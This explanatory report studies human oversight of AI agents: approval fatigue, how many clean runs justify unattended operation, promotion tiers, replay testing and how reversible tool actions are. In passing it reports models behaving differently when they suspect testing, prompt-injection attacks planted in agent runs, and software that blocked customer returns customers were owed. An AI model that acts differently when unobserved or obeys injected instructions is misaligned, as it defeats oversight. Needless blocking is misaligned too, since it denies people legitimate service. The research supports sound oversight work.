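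An acceptance rate reveals little about how carefully people review an agent's actions. In Yan's experiment, the 34 participants who had to decide on every action allowed 94% of the actions that the task required and 40% of those that went beyond it. If 2% of an agent's actions went beyond the task, people who behaved like these participants would accept 93% of all actions (0.98 × 94% + 0.02 × 40%). They would accept 92% if they blocked every excessive action and 94% if they allowed every one. Because these rates differ by only two percentage points, anyone who wants to measure care has to find out which actions people refused.

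### Fatigue and complacency

There is better evidence that prompts overload people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the software had approved actions automatically. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't file a report when nothing goes wrong.

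For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115. Participants were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. An account manager who reads every prompt in a quiet week might therefore skim them at the end of a quarter.

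Complacency can develop even without a flood of prompts. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews earlier experiments and finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, or follow the automation's wrong advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

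This research is much older than today's agents, but it studied similar conditions. On Monday at 8:00 the account manager has the run open in one window and a full inbox in another. Reminding the manager to pay attention probably won't help much, and neither will adding a second person who is just as busy.

As a machine takes over more of a job, results tend to improve while it works, but people tend to cope worse when it fails and they have to step in. The danger seems greatest once the machine also chooses what to do, rather than only gathering and analyzing information. In the Monday task, the agent starts choosing what to do when it goes from listing the expiring contracts to deciding whom to email. A manager who still picks the recipients from the list has to think about each customer, and is more likely to notice a wrong name when the agent sends the emails.

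### Fewer and better prompts

An obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask only about actions that matter. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for agents that build and run scientific computations on shared computers. The agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise alter its own permission settings. It always needs approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

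In one case, the agent was reconstructing the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Two runs had failed because parts of the required software were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the missing parts and resubmitted the computation, which finished successfully less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed only two messages in the chat.

Thareja and colleagues would let the agent resubmit a repaired computation on its own only after seeing evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. To gather that evidence, the software records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. They had not collected any answers when they wrote the paper, and most users so far have been the developers and their collaborators. The case studies show that the approval rules work as designed, but not that they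 prevent more mistakes than other rules would.

For the Monday task, this approach would let the agent read the spreadsheet and mailbox without asking, but require approval for each email and for any change to the task's own instructions. Anthropic's desktop app has a similar safeguard. A task can rewrite its own prompt or schedule only if the user starts it by hand and approves each change.

But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan's full experiment, with 113 participants, compared the group that decided on every action with two other groups. In the second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. They blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group. A difference that small may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that fewer prompts helped.

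The third group wrote standing rules before the agent started. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. All three groups still reported a high sense of control.

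Choosing "Ask" only postpones the decision, even though it seems cautious. None of the required actions involved private data, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked two excessive actions without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, though they could not have known in advance that the task would not require private data.

These results call for caution because the participants worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulation with nothing at stake. The third group also saw only the prompts that its own rules produced, and Yan cannot say why its members approved more. Participants who decided on all 18 actions spent less than two and a half minutes on them, which is far too short to test fatigue. People might still tire after weeks of harmless prompts, and a shorter list might prevent that.

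A prompt should help the person decide. In the Monday task, it could show the recipient, the text and the contract's expiry date, with a warning that the email can't be recalled once sent. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone and letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the manager refuses a reminder because the customer is angry about an outage, the agent should not send that customer a calendar invitation instead.

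Software could also learn from earlier answers, but recommendations differ on this. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, the software could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A sensible compromise would consider how the person reached the decisions. Ten approvals by someone who opened the emails and sometimes corrected them are a better basis for a rule than ten approvals made in two seconds each.

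*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting this kind of evidence, including how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also describes habituation testing, in which reviewers receive harmless but materially wrong proposals that the software blocks before they can take effect.

For the Monday task, a colleague could plant a reminder to a customer who renewed last month. If the manager approves it, the reminder isn't sent, but the company learns that nobody is really checking. At one planted error a month, ten take most of a year. If the manager caught eight of them, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Planting errors more often would give an answer sooner, but add to the prompts that tire the manager.

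## How many clean runs are enough

A clean run is one in which the reviewer finds nothing to correct or refuse. Suppose the Monday task has had ten clean runs in a row, and the account manager wants to stop approving the reminder emails. The agent may be very reliable, or it may fail often and have been lucky. A short calculation shows how often it could fail and still plausibly produce that record.

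### The bound after no failures

Let *p* be the chance that a run fails. If *p* is the same for every run, and the outcome of one run does not affect the next, the chance of *N* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. An agent that fails half the time has about one chance in a thousand of ten clean runs, so ten clean runs practically rule out that failure rate. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). For long records this is close to 3/*N*, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

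| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed, one run a week | Time needed, one run every working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 29 | 9.8% | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 59 | 5.0% | 1 year and 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2 years and 10 months | 7 months |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5 years and 9 months | 1 year and 2 months |

Ten clean Monday runs are compatible with an agent that fails one week in four. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 5% takes more than a year of clean Monday runs, and lowering it to 1% takes almost six years.

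As Taneja and Weber (2026) explain in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, the 25.9% limit is the highest failure rate that ten clean runs cannot rule out. Ten clean runs therefore cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The chance that the eleventh run fails is lower, at 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand.

Even a low failure rate adds up over many runs. A weekly task that fails 1% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year, and at 5% the chance is 93%. Taneja and Weber calculate that 1,000 unattended actions with a 0.5% failure rate lead to five failures on average. They recommend starting from the number of failures an operator can accept over a period and working back to the number of runs. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of even one failed Monday run in a year, the failure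 rate has to be below about 0.1% per run. Demonstrating that from the task's own record would take roughly 3,000 clean runs, or 58 years.

### Testing the rule of ten

Taneja and Weber apply this calculation to their own product. Their company, Pheo, sells software that checks each action an agent is about to take and determines whether a person must approve it. The software sorts actions into 33 classes and keeps a separate count for each class on each resource, such as documentation edits in one code repository. An approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches ten, those actions no longer need approval, except for 13 severe classes that always need it.

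Taneja and Weber acknowledge that nobody derived the threshold of ten clean runs. They propose that operators decide what failure rate they can tolerate for each class of work and compute the number of runs from that. In their suggested grouping, a tolerance of 10% for documentation edits and similar work requires 29 clean runs, 5% for ordinary shell commands requires 59, and 2% for changes to business logic requires 149. They admit that the product still ships with a single threshold of ten. The paper has no data on whether operators who follow the proposal have fewer failures.

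Because each failure resets the count, the rule can require many more reviewed runs than its threshold. An agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 reviewed runs, on average, to complete 59 clean ones in a row. Taneja and Weber present this as a demand on human attention, but the rule also eventually passes this agent, which fails as often as the rule is meant to exclude, because it can try again after each failure. With a threshold of ten, an agent that fails a quarter of the time qualifies after 67 runs on average.

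The 95% confidence holds only if somebody sets the number of runs in advance. A company can also decide in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support the same 5% limit. Running many tasks also weakens the guarantee. If a company has 100 tasks that each fail 5% of the time, about five of them will have no failures in their first 59 runs.

### What the reviewer contributes

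The most serious objection Taneja and Weber raise against their method is that a count of approved runs measures how often things go wrong while a person is checking, but the company then removes that person. If the account manager was stopping the bad emails, the record reflects the agent and the manager together.

Suppose the agent prepares 100 reminders over several months. The manager rejects eight because they are wrong and sends the other 92, which are all fine. Someone who looks only at the sent folder finds 92 good emails out of 92 and computes an upper limit of 3.2%. Without the manager, eight customers would have received a wrong email. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this survivorship bias, because abandoned proposals disappear before anyone builds the record. It recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action, covering approvals, modifications and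 outcomes, including what the reviewer changed.

A complete log solves much of the problem, because refusals then count as failures. But some of the reviewer's influence doesn't appear in the log. A manager may correct a wrong date in the spreadsheet on Friday, knowing that the agent will read it on Monday, or answer the agent's question before a mistake can happen. The run looks clean, but an unattended run would lack that help. Taneja and Weber know of no way to correct for this help from the log alone. A shadow run comes closer, if nobody helps the agent before comparing its work with a person's.

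### From a clean record to permission

Even a complete record justifies unattended runs only if five assumptions hold: the runs are independent, future inputs resemble past ones, the agent and its instructions stay the same, the reviewer notices failures, and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical bounds for agents with dangerous capabilities, warns that audits do not test the assumptions behind such bounds. The certified figure can change substantially when the assumptions do.

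Runs of a scheduled task are rarely fully independent. Many of the same customers appear every week under the same column headings, and an agent that reads those headings correctly once will probably do so again. Fifty-nine Monday runs therefore provide less evidence than 59 independent trials, so Taneja and Weber treat their thresholds as minimums.

For the Monday task, the assumption about future inputs is probably the weakest. If the agent always mishandles customers who hold two contracts, and such a customer comes up on one Monday in a hundred, there is a 55% chance that 59 Mondays include none. The bound allows for this, since the agent still fails only 1% of the time, but it does not allow for a change in how often the case comes up. If the company buys a competitor and half its customers then hold two contracts, the old record is almost useless. Records also do not carry over between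 kinds of action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that has restarted a service hundreds of times without trouble, which is no evidence that it can safely replace passwords and keys.

A change of model, instructions or tools also reopens the question. Song (2026) observes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that most changes affecting an agent's behavior originate outside the team that runs it. A weekly task may never build a long enough record between such changes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, added Claude Opus 4.5 to its running list of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine weeks later. A weekly task would run about nine times in that interval, and nine clean runs only support an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate.

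Every failed run that the reviewer misses is counted as a success, which makes the calculated limit on the failure rate too low. If the reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the failed runs, the limit on the true failure rate is the calculated limit divided by *d*. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught about a third of the faulty drafts. With a reviewer like that, 59 clean runs support a limit of about 15%. If the account manager catches eight of ten planted errors, the limit is about 6%. Ten tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, though, and at the low end of that estimate the limit is about 11%.

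Some failures also appear late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a restart command can finish without an error even though the service never recovers, and that colleagues may accept a code change and later have to undo it. If, over time, reviewers make fewer changes but colleagues undo more of the results, the agent should not get more autonomy. In the Monday task, a reminder may look fine at 8:15 and lead to a complaint about the wrong contract ten days later. The company should wait that long before counting the run as clean.

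The agent may also behave differently when nobody is watching. Some recent models have said during safety tests that they suspected they were being tested, so good behavior under observation is weaker evidence of good behavior without it. A supervised agent can also ask someone whether to send a reminder to a customer who has just complained, and get an answer. In an unattended run, it has to decide for itself or leave the email unsent, and the record of supervised runs may contain no example of it making that choice alone.

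### Why an agent that can do a task may still fail at it

Many published measures of ability reward an agent for succeeding once, or on average. Pass@k, for example, gives an agent credit for a test case if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The stricter pass^k, which the benchmark τ-bench introduced, requires all *k* attempts to succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt completes ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

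*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both measures for agents that operate a computer. The agents solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On roughly 42% of the tasks, an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The paper attributes the variation to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task and differences in the agent's behavior between attempts. A user can at least reduce the ambiguity by writing more exact instructions.

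Song recommends using pass^k as a test before releasing a new version of an agent. Each case must succeed three to five times in a row, with no failures on safety rules. This is a good way to find unstable behavior, but five successes on one case are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that case, so the test needs many different cases to show much.

METR measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long a human expert would need for it, and most of the tasks are in software. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder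 to measure.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and METR (2026) warns that people can't delegate every task shorter than the horizon. The Monday task might take a person an hour, but an agent with a horizon of several hours may still be too unreliable for it. Some tasks, especially those where errors are serious and hard to detect, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

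An average over many tasks also doesn't show how an agent will do on a particular one. GPT-5, a model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A recurring task is one task repeated, so a company needs to know which of these groups its task belongs to.

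METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, close to the 299 clean runs needed for a 1% limit on the failure rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Success depends on the kind of work, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Its breakdown by task type shows a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Real work also seems harder than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach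 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These are one commentator's estimates, and the OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

A more capable model may not be much more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, looking at whether agents behave consistently across runs, withstand small disturbances, fail predictably and keep their errors within bounds. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Current models may do better, but the finding is a reason not to shorten a trial just because a new model scores higher.

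### Promotion by correction rate: the Digital Apprentice

A company can track how often reviewers correct the agent instead of waiting for an unbroken series of clean runs. *The Digital Apprentice*, an earlier paper by Weber and Taneja from June 2026, bases promotion on that measure, with a separate tier for each skill.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Studies records of people at work and forms hypotheses, but produces nothing | Decides when the observation period ends |
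| L0, sandbox | Produces isolated drafts for one authorized skill | Reviews every output before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Prepares outputs that are meant to be carried out | Approves outputs before they have outside effects |
| L2, autonomous | Carries out the skill alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

L0 and L1 are both forms of draft-first mode, and L2 corresponds to unattended runs. The framework has no tier in which the agent acts while a person watches, so a skill goes straight from needing full approval to running unattended.

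A person can move a skill from observation to L0 after a set number of sessions. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs into consecutive windows of equal size. The correction rate of a window, ρ, is the number of outputs that needed a human correction divided by the number of outputs. To promote a skill after window *t*, the system needs all of the following:

- The correction rate has fallen over the last three windows: ρ(*t*) < ρ(*t* − 3).
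- The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling: ρ(*t*) ≤ τ.
- If the company has a validated automatic quality score, a set share of the outputs in the window reaches a minimum score.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Suppose each window holds 20 reminder emails and the ceiling is 5%. The manager corrects four emails in the first window, then three, two and one. The correction rate falls from 20% to 5%, so the reminders qualify after 80 emails if the manager agrees and any quality score is high enough. At 12 emails a week, that takes about seven weeks.

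The system lowers a skill's tier automatically, without anyone's permission, when the correction rate passes a separate limit or the inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, the skill must meet every condition again and receive a new authorization. The framework also includes checking why quality fell, since the agent may have become worse, the professional's own method may have changed, or the scoring criteria may have shifted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise allows demotion to be faster than promotion, and suggests a waiting period to stop a task from moving back and forth between levels.

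The promotion formula requires a falling correction rate, so an agent that never needed a correction cannot be promoted. The rate can also fall by chance. With windows of 20 and a constant error rate of 10%, an agent meets that condition about 39% of the time. The ceiling is a better safeguard, but the framework doesn't specify its value. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner's proposal to start at roughly 95% unmodified approvals. One correction in 20 outputs meets that standard but is compatible with a true rate of up to 21.6%.

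Corrections also change the agent. The system stores them as examples that steer later outputs within hours, and may eventually use them to retrain the model. This should improve the work, but the four windows in the example then come from four slightly different agents. After promotion to L2, the correction rate becomes less useful because people stop reviewing outputs and so stop correcting them. The rate could stay low while the emails get worse, unless somebody keeps checking a sample. Even before promotion, a low rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The paper recommends periodically planting errors to detect this.

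The pilot provides little evidence for the scheme. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the agent could only search a collection of professional material, and 0.957 when the system had turned that material into explicit guidance on method and style. The average fell to 0.930 on a new topic, and a different way of generating answers raised it back to 0.957. The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, and it uses scores from before any human check. The pilot also did not test whether the promotion and demotion rules work, and nobody has shown that a skill promoted by this formula goes on to perform well unsupervised.

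### Gathering evidence faster

The company could test the agent on past Mondays instead of waiting for 59 new ones. It would rebuild the spreadsheet and mailbox as they stood on each of the past 52 Mondays, run the agent on the copies without letting it send anything, and compare its reminders with those the account manager sent. If all 52 replays were clean, the upper limit would be 5.6%.

This assumes that the copies are faithful. A spreadsheet that already shows a later renewal gives the agent information it would not have had, and a tidied copy leaves out the blank cells and failed lookups that cause trouble in real runs. Song recommends keeping such defects in the test data. The replay software should also match each recorded response to the agent's request, because the agent may read the mailbox and the spreadsheet in a different order from one week to the next. If the agent makes a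 request that has no recorded answer, the replay is invalid from that point on.

The weeks used for testing also have to differ from those used to improve the instructions. If the manager rewrites a sentence because the agent failed on the copy from March 9, a later clean result on that copy proves little. Song reserves a set of cases for the final test and replaces any case that somebody inspects while fixing a problem. Replaying each Monday five times would show whether the agent is consistent, but those 260 runs still cover only 52 different weeks.

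A replay cannot show how the live system will respond. Song's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* compares replay with paper trading, which tests an investment strategy without real money. Success may show that the strategy stays within its limits, but not how it will perform in a real market, where an order may be only partly filled or a provider may fail. Similarly, a replayed reminder cannot bounce or bring an angry reply. Song therefore requires a limited live trial after a successful simulation.

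Counting emails instead of runs is quicker still. With 12 reminders a week, the agent reaches 60 in five weeks, and 60 clean emails give an upper limit of 4.9%. That limit applies to each email. If 5% of emails are wrong, a Monday with 12 reminders has a 46% chance of including at least one bad one. The calculation also treats the emails as independent, although a misread date column would spoil all 12. If emails in the same run always succeed or fail together, the company has only five trials, and the upper limit is 45%. The right limit is probably between 4.9% and 45%, depending on how many of the agent's errors come from shared steps rather than individual customers.

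The company could also pool records from similar tasks, such as reminders sent by two regional offices. Pooling assumes that the tasks fail at similar rates, which is doubtful if one office keeps a tidy spreadsheet and the other does not. Taneja and Weber consider both pooling and a statistical method that lowers the estimate of reliability after a rejection without discarding the earlier history. If a rejection came after 58 clean runs, their current counter would go back to zero. An estimate that started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance that the next run fails at 3.3%.

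Testing an agent on deliberately difficult cases can uncover in one afternoon a fault that might not appear in two years of Monday runs. Song suggests starting with 8 to 20 situations that include ordinary cases, borderline ones, missing data and hostile inputs. For the Monday task, these could include a customer who renewed yesterday, a blank expiry date, and an email with hidden instructions for the agent. The results are little help in estimating the overall failure rate, because difficult cases may be far more common in the test than in real life.

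*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends working out beforehand whether the record can become long enough to support a decision. Some actions happen too rarely for that, even if every outcome is clean. If the company announces price changes by email twice a year, the agent would need almost 30 years to collect 59 clean announcements.

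## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and for how long

An action that happens twice a year can't build up a useful record of clean runs, so a company needs another reason to let an agent take it alone. One possible reason is that somebody could undo a mistake. Reversibility is how fully people can restore the state before an action, and it depends on who tries and when. A wrong status in a tracker may take seconds to correct right after the run, but much longer a month later, after colleagues have edited the same row.

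### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. A version history or a copy saved before the action must record the earlier state in full. The actor must already have the authority to write it back without help from another person. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the agent wrongly marks a renewed customer as "leaving". Restoring the old status undoes the mistake completely if the tracker keeps old values, the agent can edit the row, and nobody has opened the tracker yet. An activity log might preserve the old value, but the agent may still lack permission to write it back. If a salesperson has already cancelled a visit to that customer, correcting the tracker won't reinstate the visit.

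Undoing an action requires authority, so how hard it is to undo depends on who is trying. An administrator may be able to recover a deleted folder from last night's backup, while the agent that deleted it cannot.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. Two of the examples below involve Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project's files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
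|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify someone | Saving a new version of a project in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table, which may leave traces after deletion |
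| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask every time | Clearing the changes queued for the next version in Git |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | Running an arbitrary command that changes a database |

An action with several effects takes the class of its least reversible effect, and an unfamiliar tool counts as R4 until someone classifies it. The class can also depend on what the agent asks the tool to do. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data, so the first word doesn't prove the command belongs in R0.

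The classes assume that a tool does what the agent requested. They cover an agent requesting the wrong status, but not a tracker bug that writes the correct status to the wrong row.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration brings back the earlier state, while compensation offsets an effect without bringing that state back. A refund for a wrong charge is compensation, because it returns the customer's money but not the time they may have spent on the phone to get it.

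The idea comes from database research, where a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Because very long transactions hold up shorter ones, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other work happen in between. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the partial result. But other users can see each step as soon as it finishes, so they may act on a result that the system later amends.

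*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* applies the idea to a trip that a customer books through several services, each with its own database. No single database can cancel the whole trip, and a customer who tries again after a failure may book parts of it twice. According to *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, each tool call an agent makes resembles one step of a saga, except that nobody wrote the compensating step.

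In the Monday task, the agent might mark twelve customers as "reminder sent" in the tracker, and the email service might then fail after delivering only five emails. The tracker would be wrong for seven customers. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the agent should reset those seven rows or retry the seven emails.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) builds on sagas to study what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working on it. It divides actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. The paper uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, although the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or several times. It mainly argues that a more capable model cannot remove the extra work or limits created by what an agent has already done. The agent has to carry out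 the compensation if a compensable action conflicts with the new request, and it cannot fully satisfy the request if an irreversible action conflicts with it.

One proposed method is meant to limit the damage when a new request conflicts with actions the agent has already taken. The agent finds the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse, goes back to just before it, compensates from there and keeps all the earlier work. On a benchmark with simulated tools, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 and discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 3.17 and 11.41 when the agent undid everything and started again. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment didn't test whether compensation works on real people and services.

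The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Each classification fits some emails. If a reminder gives the wrong expiry date, a quick correction leaves the customer with the right date and perhaps some irritation. But a correction can't undo the disclosure if the reminder mentions another customer's price.

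The company has to set the permission before anyone knows which mistake the agent will make, so R4 is the safer class for emails that the agent writes freely. There is a stronger reason to class emails as compensable if the agent can only fill in a name and a date in a fixed template, although it could still send one to the wrong person.

### How far people agree on the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0 because these only read. They put 115 in R4, which is 21.5% of all the tools and more than half of those that change anything. Only 31 went into R1. The labels are drafts written with AI help, and they describe what a tool could do rather than what happened when agents used it.

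Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the original label for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for 6. The biggest disagreement was over R1, the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Sufi kept one of the 31 R1 tools in that class and moved the other 30 to a higher class. Of the 34 R4 tools reviewed, 30 stayed in R4.

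The review is weak evidence about which labels are correct, because a coauthor carried it out and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. One proposal put a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file. But the review shows how much a label depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. The company would have to settle those questions for its own tracker rather than rely on a published label.

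Suppliers' descriptions of their tools are no substitute for separate labels. Tools on this protocol can carry hints, such as that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into classes, and the result differed from their own labels for 118. For 20 tools, the hints would have allowed an action without approval where the labels required it, and for 41, the hints would have required approval where the labels did not. There is also no hint for compensation, so the conversion never put a tool in class R2.

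To test the classes in practice, they went through 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the points where their software would have asked for approval. Every run used an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and in 949 of them the test's designers had planted hidden instructions for the agent. Once an agent has read data in a session, the software treats any later call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

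In 29 of the runs, the attack succeeded and the researchers could tell which action was responsible. The software would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. It would have required approval for the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks.

In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have issued 1,904 prompts and the simpler rule 1,895, so the classes did not reduce the number of prompts. The replay can't show how people would have answered the prompts or what the agents would have done next.

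### When an undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether supposedly reversible actions could be undone. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but also erased the colleague's edit.

Two other methods protected the colleague's work. One restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since, so here it left the agent's mistake in place. The other, a three-way merge, compared the original file, the agent's version and the current one, then removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

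The same thing happened in SQLite, a database program. The agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but destroyed the colleague's row, so the undo would have passed a check that only compared the starting and final states. A better method was to save a row's old value and write it back only if the row still contained what the agent had written. That preserved every later edit, but left the agent's change in place wherever a colleague had since edited the same row.

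A standard Git undo command steps back by one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Undoing a commit that completed a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was pending. The R1 label for committing is therefore too generous unless it comes with conditions.

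The tianpan.co blog post *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) argues that whether an action can be undone depends on the system it is taken in. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed browser tabs, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. An agent that closes a tab can therefore do no harm or destroy a colleague's half-written email, depending on the browser and the editor.

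All these experiments used invented data, and the researchers chose situations to test particular claims, so the results can't show how often an undo fails in practice. The experiments also didn't include two people editing at the same time, which would probably make recovery harder.

### Working out the undo beforehand

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. Someone first records, for each tool, which action would reverse or compensate for it. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches these entries for a complete sequence of undo steps, checks any conditions against the current data, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1.

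An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence that the entry's author assigned to it. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is a weight for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. With *w* = 0.95 and *ℓ* = 0.1, the score is 0.855. Sending a message to an outside recipient or using up something irreplaceable scores zero.

A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.80. If the agent makes a fully reversible update to the tracker and then emails a customer, the sequence scores zero because the email does.

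The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six AI models. On the airline tasks, average scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software had often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have been entitled to.

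It is also unclear whether the undo sequences caused the gains. In one variant, the software had no usable undo entries for the airline, so it blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. Making a weak agent do less may have been enough to raise the score. Kang and colleagues never ran any of the undo sequences, and their task scores do not measure how much harm the software prevented.

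The approach could still help a reviewer, who can check a written recovery plan before approving an action. But if it were used to decide what an agent may do alone, it would block every reminder in the Monday task, no matter how accurate the emails were.

### Four difficult cases

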